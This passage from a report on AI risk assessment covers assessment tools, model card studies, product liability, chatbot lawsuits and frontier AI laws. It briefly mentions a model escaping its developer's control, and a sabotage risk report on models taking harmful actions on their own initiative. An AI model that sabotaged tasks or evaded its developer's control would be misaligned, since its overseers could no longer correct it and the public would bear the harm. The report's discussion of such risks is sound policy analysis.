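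A larger survey suggests that most engineers would not refuse in the first place. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley and found that most recognized their products' influence on civil liberties and political debate. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of the 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands were about as compliant when asked about personal data. However, the question about freedoms was broad. One example of such a feature was a security tool that monitors citizens, which some developers may have considered justified.

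Managers can also prevent objections from arising. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) points out that executives sometimes keep engineers from learning the full scope of a controversial project. Engineers cannot assess the risks of uses they don't know about. The paper also argues that engineers who do protest often resign or are replaced while the company carries on.

*The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, based on interviews with 40 developers, concludes instead that they have some authority to intervene but often do not realize it. Both findings may hold, but for different decisions. Developers do not need a manager's permission to run one more test or mention a bug in a code review, but they may need it to delay a release or drop a feature that a client has paid for.

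One of Widder's interviewees thought that managers would take an ultimatum more seriously if they stood to lose a large group of employees. Only one of the 21 mentioned unions, and he had tried on his own to organize his colleagues. Some companies let engineers who object to a project move to other work. One respondent's employer had a rule that nobody had to take part in military projects. Another respondent, who had changed projects, said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." Moving spares the engineer but leaves the product to colleagues who are less worried about it.

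## Tools and documents for assessing AI risk since 2018

Companies and researchers have built tools and templates to help engineers test AI products and write down risks, and practitioners have used them more widely since about 2023. In experiments, some of these tools helped people list more harms or explain their decisions better, but none of the experiments measured whether a product became safer.

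### What engineers do with them

A fairness toolkit is a software library that compares a model's results for different groups of people. Well-known examples are Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool. The engineer supplies the model's decisions, the correct answers and each person's group, then chooses a metric. The toolkit returns a number or a chart.

Choosing the metric is the hard part. Suppose the invented hospital also has a model that picks which discharged patients a pharmacist will phone, and an engineer tests it on past patients.

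| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Needed a call | 200 | 100 |
| Picked by the model | 200 | 100 |
| Needed a call and picked | 160 | 80 |

Disparate impact, a common metric, compares the share of each group that the model picked. The model picked 20% of the men and 10% of the women, so it looks unfair to women. Equal opportunity, another metric, compares only the people who needed a call. The model picked 80% of them in both groups, so it looks fair. The second metric seems more sensible here, since the aim is to reach people who need help. But if doctors had overlooked some of the women's problems, the data would undercount the women who needed a call, and the toolkit could not detect that.

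A model card is a document that developers publish with a model to explain its purpose, test results and limitations. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, later adopted it. The hospital's engineers could check the card to see whether the developer had tested the model on children's doses.

An impact assessment template covers one use of a system rather than the model in general. The template in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) has sections on the system's use, its risks, ways to reduce them, its benefits, and who is responsible for it. Engineers fill in the template by answering 32 prompts and rate the likelihood and impact of each risk as high, medium or low.

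Teams use checklists to confirm whether they have taken particular steps, such as testing for bias. Early fairness checklists rarely became part of daily work. Deng and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Michael Madaio and colleagues, who found that data scientists and product managers rewrote the items and built them into tools they already used.

Some newer tools use a language model to suggest possible harms while an engineer is still writing a prompt or describing a product.

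### Farsight, step by step

Researchers at Google developed Farsight for people who build AI applications by writing prompts. It runs inside the program where they write them. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the tool with a fictional English teacher, Rosa, who has too many essays to mark and writes a prompt to have a language model comment on them.

1. Farsight compares Rosa's prompt with more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures and counts the similar ones. It finds enough to turn a small symbol on her screen into a warning.
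2. She clicks the symbol and sees the most similar articles. They are mostly about students who cheat, which is not her concern. Below them, a language model has listed possible uses of her application, including "teachers use it to provide feedback on student writing", and a harm for each use. In this case, students may feel that the feedback is not personal.
3. She opens a diagram that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people affected, then to the harms. The language model fills in the branches, and she can change them. She rates the impersonal feedback as very severe and deletes a suggestion that teachers could lose their jobs.
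4. Next to "teacher" is an empty box with the words "increased labor?" Rosa realizes that checking the AI's comments might take longer than marking the essays herself, and she adds this to the diagram.
5. She decides that the harms outweigh the convenience, stops work on the application and saves the diagram to discuss with colleagues.

The warning symbol reflects how closely a prompt resembles past news stories. An application that could hurt people in a way no journalist has reported would therefore get no warning. The fourth step is more promising, because the software offers only a category and Rosa has to think of the harm herself.

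### Tests of four tools

Wang and colleagues first showed early designs to 10 Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI typically considered harms when writing prompts. One software engineer said, "I don't use policy tools unless I have to."

The researchers then tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. Each participant first spent up to 10 minutes listing possible harms from an email summarizer, without help. Next, they listed harms from software that detects toxic text. For this task, a third used Farsight, a third used a simpler version without the branching diagram, and a third used a written guide based on existing methods. Finally, all participants listed harms from an article summarizer, again without help.

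The Farsight group listed an average of 2.4 more harms on the last task than on the first. The group with the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and the group with the written guide listed 0.1 fewer. Nobody had help on the last task, so the first two groups had learned something and were not just copying the software's suggestions. The researchers did not test them again later, so the effect may have been brief.

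A longer list of harms is not necessarily a better one. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the researchers, rated the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms that participants listed. None of the aids significantly changed the average ratings. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. Ratings this inconsistent could easily have missed a real difference in quality. They also suggest that whether an impact assessment rates a risk "high" or "low" depends heavily on who fills it in.

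Bogucka and colleagues tested the impact assessment template by asking people to judge a completed report. They first revised the template with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts. Two people who had worked on an app for improving meetings then responded to the prompts, and the researchers arranged their responses into a report. Another 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts compared this report with one that had much the same content in a more generic format. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope. They also rated both templates as easy to fill in, although they had only read completed reports.

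*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts the risk section of a model card. It searches similar models' cards and reports of AI incidents for risks, and uses a language model to rewrite them in a standard format. The tool links each risk to likely uses of the model and suggests ways to reduce it. When the researchers tried it on popular models, it found 75% of the risks that developers had listed on the cards, but only 20% of the risks it suggested matched a listed one. They examined its output for ten of the models and judged that most of the suggested risks were relevant but missing from the cards.

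In a first study, 50 developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants, and 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to the model's own card. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models and explained why, then read about the risks and chose again. Everyone did this once with RiskRAG's reports and once with the ordinary cards. Developers gave better explanations with RiskRAG, naming more risks and more ways to reduce them. Designers' explanations also improved, but the improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant.

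The developers changed their choice of model only slightly more often after reading RiskRAG's reports (82%) than after reading the ordinary cards (76%), a difference of two people. The researchers had deliberately picked models of similar quality, so the study could not show whether anyone made a better choice.

The newest of these tools, from November 2026, searches for past incidents that could happen again in a new product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, collected 2,034 incidents and compared them with products on eight features, such as the industry, the type of AI and the intended users. The score for each incident is

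$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{8} \beta_i m_i + \beta_{\text{text}}\, s + b\right)$$

Here m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature i and 0 otherwise, and s is the similarity of their descriptions. The weights β and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. RiskLens shows the user the five highest-scoring incidents. A language model then writes scenarios of how something similar could happen in the new product and suggests precautions. The user can also see and change ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

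The formula can undervalue incidents from outside the hospital's industry. For example, a misplaced decimal point in trading software could be a valuable warning for an assistant that writes doses, but the incident would get no credit for matching the industry. When 21 people familiar with AI tried RiskLens, they pointed out missing information of this kind. The researchers added 13 features, including how the failure happened, which groups were vulnerable and what safeguards existed.

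A language model rated RiskLens's recommendations above those of a generic method in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 91.4% with the added features and revised judging criteria. Tang and colleagues checked a sample of the original comparisons against human opinion. But they had also trained the scoring formula on a language model's relevance ratings, so the result may partly reflect similarities between language models. The comparisons measured how relevant the suggested incidents were, not what teams did about them.

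### How full model cards are

Model cards are the easiest of these documents to study because most are public. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. Rao and colleagues report that it found a section on risks and limitations in only 17% of the cards, and in 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models.

Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 model cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had text identical to another card's. Only about 2,700 cards, or 1 in 170, contributed a distinct risk section. Some copying is reasonable, because many models are modified versions of other models and share their faults, but a modification can also introduce new faults.

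By August 2025, Hugging Face had about 2 million models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of them had a model card and that the median card had 238 words.

The most recent count, from January 2026, covers only the 500 most downloaded models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that 498 had a card and 75% had fields specifically about safety. The earlier study found risk sections in 39% of the top 100, but cards have not necessarily improved since then, because the newer study covered different models and searched for safety-related keywords, which a single sentence can contain. Many safety sections were general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe how the developer had tested it.

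Among these 500 models, the number of downloads had almost no relationship with how much a model's card covered safety. Coverage varied more by developer, with cards from Meta and Google using many of the keywords and cards for the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, using few.

Developers are more thorough about information that helps people use their models than about risks and limitations. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular model cards and found sample code in 17, but a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture, while about 60% listed unsuitable uses.

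Self-interest could explain the difference. *What's documented in AI?* added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate correlation with more downloads. A card may therefore bring its author more users, which Rogers would call a relative advantage, but its risk section mostly benefits other people. Cards are also highly observable, which normally helps a practice spread, but here it also lets developers copy the text without doing an assessment.

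### How people misuse the tools

A team that runs a fairness toolkit may understand little of what the toolkit calculates. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every available metric without knowing what each one meant, then used the metrics they had picked to argue that their model was fair. Almost any model will do well on some metrics if a team runs enough of them. The hospital's engineer could argue that the model is fair by reporting that it picked 80% of both the men and the women who needed a call, and leaving out the other result.

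Graphs can mislead in a similar way. Interpretability tools estimate which inputs most influenced a model's prediction and usually show the result as a graph. In a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, data scientists put too much trust in graphs they did not fully understand. When a model behaved suspiciously, they used the graphs to explain the behaviour away instead of investigating it. Several studies since 2023 have found the same problem.

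Even an engineer who understands the metrics can miss the cause of a problem, because most tools examine only a model's outputs. A toolkit could show the hospital that dangerous doses are more common in drafts for children, but not that the training data included few children or that the people who labelled it knew little about children's medicine. Nor would it prompt anyone to ask whether an assistant should write children's doses at all. Standard fairness toolkits are also little help in judging a chatbot's long conversations.

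A different limitation of Farsight is that it lists harms without helping anyone reduce them. Some participants felt anxious or overwhelmed as a result. One warned that people have an "empathy quota" and might use it up on the wrong problems. Wang and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff stop reacting to alarms that rarely require action. The researchers later added links to safety resources.

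### Less effort without less thought

Many practitioners want software to do the writing. Six participants in the study of the impact assessment template asked for automated tools to fill it in, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) presents a tool that drafts model cards. But a language model could easily write that the hospital's assistant "may produce incorrect doses" and recommend human oversight, which is true of any such product, and someone could submit that text without having thought about this one. Only a test would reveal the problem with children's drafts. An AI agent could run that test, but only if it had access to the hospital's data and was asked to compare age groups.

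Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. They did not study risk assessments, but neutrality would be a serious fault in one, because the last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Still, fewer people would probably use a laborious tool. Practitioners in several studies said fairness toolkits made the work easier to start, since they no longer had to write every test themselves. Deng and colleagues report that tools from universities often do not fit the way companies develop products, and cite several studies calling for tools that do. Participants found Farsight significantly easier to use than the written guide. This is consistent with Facebook's experience with Infer, where engineers fixed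 far more problems when its warnings appeared during code review. However, Wang and colleagues tested Farsight in sessions they had arranged, so they could not show how many engineers would choose to use it in their own work.

The language models behind these tools are now old. Farsight's examples used Google's PaLM 2, while RiskRAG and RiskLens used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Current models would probably suggest more relevant harms, which could make engineers even more willing to accept a draft without checking it.

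A team could preserve some independent thought by having engineers write down their own view before they see the software's output. In the second RiskRAG study, participants chose a model and explained why before reading about its risks. Most of the developers then changed their choice, even when they had read only the ordinary model cards.

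## Liability for software and AI up to December 2026

A company that releases a dangerous product without assessing the risks may save money, because the harm falls mostly on other people. Liability is meant to make the company pay for that harm. An injured person usually sues the company rather than its engineers, so a claim can change an engineer's work only indirectly, through several other people.

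### How a lawsuit could reach an engineer

Suppose a company sells the invented hospital its dosing assistant, and a child dies of an overdose that the assistant drafted. The family sues the company. At the next renewal, the company's insurer asks how it tests for overdoses and raises the premium. The company's lawyers start reviewing each release, and its directors fund testing. The product team then requires every version to pass a test on children's doses before release. An engineer who joins a year later runs that test for every release but may never hear about the child.

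The chain can break at any point. The insurer may charge every customer the same. The lawyers may accept a line in the manual telling staff to check each dose, which is the weakest kind of control. The company may fix only the fault that cost it money, as the telecoms firm did after the lawsuit over call records.

Plaintiffs sometimes sue individuals. A suit over a teenager's death named the two founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, and suits over ChatGPT name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An ordinary engineer is a much less attractive target, because she has less money than her employer, and the employer is generally liable for what she does at work.

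### How much care a company will buy

In the standard economic model, a company spends on safety until the next step would cost more than the expected payments it avoids. Write A(n) for the number of injuries expected in a year after n rounds of safety testing, D for the payment per injury, s for the share of injuries that lead to a payment, and C for the cost of a round. Another round is worth buying if

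$$s\,D\,[A(n) - A(n+1)] > C$$

Suppose the dosing company expects 2 serious injuries a year with no testing, and each round of testing halves the number. A round costs $300,000 a year, and each injury costs the company $1 million. The first round saves $1 million and the second saves $500,000. The third would save only $250,000, less than it costs, so the company stops at two.

| Share of injuries the company pays for | Rounds of testing it buys | Injuries left per year |
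|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0 | 2 |

The company in the last row has a financial reason not to test, since a first round of testing would cost $300,000 and save it $250,000. The model also assumes that managers know how many injuries a round of testing prevents. They usually don't know this for rare failures, and a company that has never been sued may assume the number is zero.

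Companies do not pay for every injury their products cause, partly because victims can struggle to prove the cause. The Therac-25's first victim was told that the machine could not have burned her, and the evidence that it could was in AECL's software. A patient who receives an overdose may already be very ill, which makes it harder to show that the overdose harmed her, and the records of what the assistant drafted may belong to the company she wants to sue.

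Software licences also commonly disclaim responsibility for harm or limit it to the price of the product. The hospital signed such a licence, though the patient did not, so the hospital may be unable to recover from the supplier what it pays her.

Finally, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a startup with $20 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the startup can lose only its $20 million, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend $300,000 on removing the danger. This limit on liability matters most for the rare disasters that risk assessment is supposed to catch.

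### What happened with medical devices

Medical devices offer some of the best measurements of how companies respond to liability, though most of them concern innovation rather than safety.

When the small company Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 after its jaw implants failed, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in them. Other suppliers realized that they could face large claims over a product that earned them very little, and some stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used this rise in the suppliers' risk as a natural experiment. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while polymer patenting showed no significant change, so the suppliers' legal risk mainly affected the companies that depended on them.

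AI products have a similar supply chain. A developer that sells one general-purpose model for thousands of uses might earn little from hospitals and so forbid medical use, which would stop safe medical products along with dangerous ones.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), the same two economists looked at what happens after patients sue device makers. Companies, including those that had not been sued, became less likely to introduce new products in the same device category. The decline did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow. This fits the idea that companies learn from lawsuits against their competitors, but it does not show what they learned. They may have held back unsafe devices, useful ones, or both.

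The Supreme Court's decision in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) provides a test in the opposite direction, because it suddenly removed much of the liability faced by makers of the riskiest devices. The court held, by 8 to 1, that federal law blocks many state-law claims over a device that has FDA premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the blocked claims include negligent design, testing and labelling, to the extent that they would impose requirements beyond the federal ones.

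*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals then rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. Companies evidently noticed the change in the law, but more approvals could mean more lifesaving devices or more hazardous ones, and only injury data could show which.

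### What breach notification laws achieved

Laws on data breaches come closer to measuring harm. By about 2022, every US state required companies to tell people when their personal data might have been exposed. People can hardly sue over a breach they never hear about, and companies that must announce breaches have a reason to prevent them, but these laws do not themselves make companies pay for the harm.

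Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, then at Carnegie Mellon University, compared identity theft in states that had adopted data breach notification laws with states that had not. An early version of their study used data from 2002 to 2007 and found a reduction of about 2%, which the security expert Schneier summed up as "not so much" in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The published version, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), put the reduction at 6.1%, but only for identity theft caused by data breaches. The two results are close, because the published study reports that corporate breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, and 6.1% of 35% is about 2% of the total.

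Even this small effect may not come from engineers improving security, since people who receive a notice can reduce fraud themselves by cancelling a card or watching their accounts. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) still called the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". The laws are hard to evaluate partly because they differ. Some require a report to a regulator, some let individuals sue, and some let the company judge whether a breach is serious enough to announce. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research that tries to separate the effects of these versions, using reports of identity theft since 2000.

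### The new European rules

From December 9, 2026, the EU will treat software as a product for liability purposes under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces a law from 1985. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products marketed "after 9 December 2026". The old law continues to cover products marketed before that day, so neither would have applied to a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

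A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. If the hospital's vendor knew that doctors would use its assistant for children, it could hardly defend itself by citing a low error rate among adults.

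Several articles deal directly with the weaknesses in the economic model.

| Obstacle for the injured person | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| The company holds the evidence | If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose it. If the company fails to, the court presumes a defect |
| The system is too complex to explain | If proof is excessively difficult and a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it |
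| A contract disclaims liability | The disclaimer has no effect against the injured person |
| The maker is outside the EU | The importer or the maker's authorised representative is liable too |
| Nobody liable can pay | Governments may set up compensation schemes, but do not have to |

Companies can rebut the presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has opted out of that defence. For software, that time includes the whole period the maker controls the product, for instance by being able to update it. A maker that learns of a dangerous fault after release therefore can't rely on what it knew at launch. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. Both rules give it a reason to repeat its risk assessment after release, as ISO 14971 requires device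 makers to do.

Whoever changes a product can also become liable for it. A hospital that substantially modified an assistant it had bought and put it into service without the vendor's involvement would count as its manufacturer. Under one test, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product in a way that the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, so the thoroughness of that assessment helps determine who is liable.

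The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not compensate someone who is wrongly refused a loan because a model is biased. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made suing over careless use of AI easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a company's fault and the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over harms outside the product directive, such as discrimination, still depend on each country's law.

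The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of most connected products, including software, to assess cybersecurity risks, document them and fix vulnerabilities after release. Medical devices fall under separate rules. The text adopted in 2024 phases in the act's duties. From September 11, 2026, makers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The remaining duties begin on December 11, 2027. Regulators can fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, less than the maximum under the GDPR.

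The act can also matter in private lawsuits. Under the product directive, a court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A claimant could use this presumption against a company that skipped the required security work.

### Suits over chatbots

American courts have had to consider whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability developed around physical goods such as cars and medicines. McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product* (2026) describes this framework as under pressure from lawsuits over social media and AI. In May 2026, Google argued that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuited to product liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

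The first prominent case went against that view. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), she alleged that long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots led to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue. Futurism reported that the judge also rejected an early argument that the chatbots' output was protected speech. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) concludes from the case that a chatbot may count as a product and not just a service or a form of expression. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the product was defective or had caused the death.

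In early 2026 a San Francisco judge combined suits against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared questions. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 suits, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager, brought one of the cases. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family relies partly on strict liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is much the same test as the European directive uses.

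Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the suit closest to the hospital example. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. A pharmacist could have caught the mistake in the hospital, but no pharmacist checks a consumer chatbot's answers, so its maker has to rely on controls inside the product.

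OpenAI disputes that it is liable for what users do. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. How far a company should foresee such acts is a question about risk assessment as much as law. OpenAI could not have predicted this particular attack from a list of hazards, but a user planning violence would be an obvious hazard to list.

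A separate line of cases concerns false statements. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to have a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed. Like the Garcia ruling, this ruling only allowed the case to proceed.

Companies can change their products long before a verdict. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, which Psychiatric Times (2026) describes as a response to criticism. This large change did not require any engineer to become more aware of the danger. But regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the company, so the lawsuits may be only part of the reason for the ban. The ban also does not show that fewer children came to harm, since some may have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

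### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its accounts suggest that it would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits against it.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, first reported by 404 Media. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company said that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the reported figures do not show how large they were.

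The case better illustrates what happens when a defendant runs out of money. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million and reported that the company planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney. Anyone with an unpaid claim may have to share what is left with other creditors, and a company in this position has little more to lose from another lawsuit.

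### What insurers do

Insurance can preserve or remove a company's incentive to be careful. If the dosing company paid a flat premium for insurance that covered every claim, a round of testing would cost it $300,000 and save it nothing. If the insurer charged less to companies that test, testing would save the company money on its premium. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic control. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require customers to protect their accounts with a second login step besides the password.

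To price AI risk in this way, insurers need to know how often AI products cause harm and which precautions work, but they have few past claims to learn from. Many have instead tried to exclude the risk from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In July, Claims Journal carried a headline about growing interest in AI exclusions. A few specialist insurers do sell cover for AI failures, sometimes after testing the system themselves.

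An insurance exclusion makes a large company bear its own losses, which may make it more careful. A small company may go without cover, and the people it harms would then be worse off than before because nobody could pay them.

### Whether it is dangerous to write risks down

Companies worry that a written risk assessment proves they knew about a danger. If an engineer records that her product might kill children, a lawyer may later read that record to a jury. Psychiatric Times predicts that plaintiffs in chatbot cases will argue that companies withheld what they knew, as plaintiffs argued against social media companies.

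Some evidence supports this worry. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Doing the analysis did not protect a company from punitive damages, and respondents tended to award more against companies that had put a higher value on a life, so a company could do worse in court for having taken safety more seriously. However, the cases were hypothetical, and a real jury would also hear the company's explanation.

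Companies also seem to act on this worry. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. Lawyers often took charge of the investigation to keep its findings confidential. Some told the outside investigators not to recommend improvements, or kept the investigators' conclusions from the company's own staff. The engineers responsible for preventing further breaches might therefore never learn how the breach happened. This research concerns investigations after an incident. Lawyers have less reason to interfere with an assessment before release, when nobody has been hurt and the problem can still be fixed.

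The law has also made it riskier for companies not to record or disclose risks. A European claimant does not have to show that the company knew of the defect, so a written assessment is less damaging there than in a suit that depends on carelessness. A company that fails to disclose relevant evidence faces a presumption against it, and the Cyber Resilience Act will make the security assessment compulsory. A written assessment can help the defence if it shows that engineers found the hazard and controlled it, but the most damaging document is one that identifies a serious risk with no record of a response.

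That last point could encourage companies to fix what they find, or to stop looking for problems they can't afford to fix. An engineer may also describe a risk too vaguely for any lawyer to use, which makes the description useless to colleagues too. For example, "The assistant may produce incorrect doses" is safe to disclose in court, but engineers need a finding like "6 in 10,000 drafts for children are dangerous" to know what to repair, and that is not safe to disclose.

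A 2005 federal law gives American hospitals a partial solution. They can send reports of errors and near misses to approved patient safety organizations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those reports in court. The law doesn't protect ordinary medical records, so injured patients can still find out what happened to them. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' candid notes while leaving test results and system logs available to courts. It would be difficult to stop companies from labelling other records as candid notes to protect them too.

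## Frontier AI laboratories and new legal duties, 2023 to 2026

Liability makes a company pay after somebody gets hurt, which is little help against harms too large for any company to pay for. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, worry about harms of that size, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. These companies began to assess such risks in 2023 under their own rules. A European law has required some of this work since August 2025, and a Californian law has since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027.

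### Rules the companies wrote for themselves

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in much the same way. The company names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon or automating AI research, and sets a threshold for each. It tests new models against the thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. Under ISO 14971, engineers start from a device's intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the frameworks start from what the model can do.

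Anthropic's policy at first dealt mainly with people who misuse a model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own initiative and contribute to a catastrophe. It rated the risk as very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report as practice for possible future duties. It also released an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Like the FDA's year without penalties, the exercise gave the company a chance to make its first mistakes before much depended on the result.

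A company that writes its own rules can also relax them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the objection of Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop, whatever competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. His broader defence is that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible. This strategy relies on mimetic pressure, and competitors can presumably copy a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one.

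### What the laws require

California's SB 53 makes the voluntary framework mandatory for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computing. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition would not cover an assistant that caused fatal overdoses in children one at a time, in separate incidents.

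| Rule | In force | What it asks of the company | What that means for engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Attacking their own model to find its faults, and documenting the results |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Running the tests that the framework promises; passing incidents on |
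| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Much the same, but with much less time to investigate an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | Keeping records that an outsider can check |
| White House accord | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Safety team, outside auditor, internal controls; all voluntary | Staffing the team and building the controls |

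The EU AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which affect many more companies. These rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

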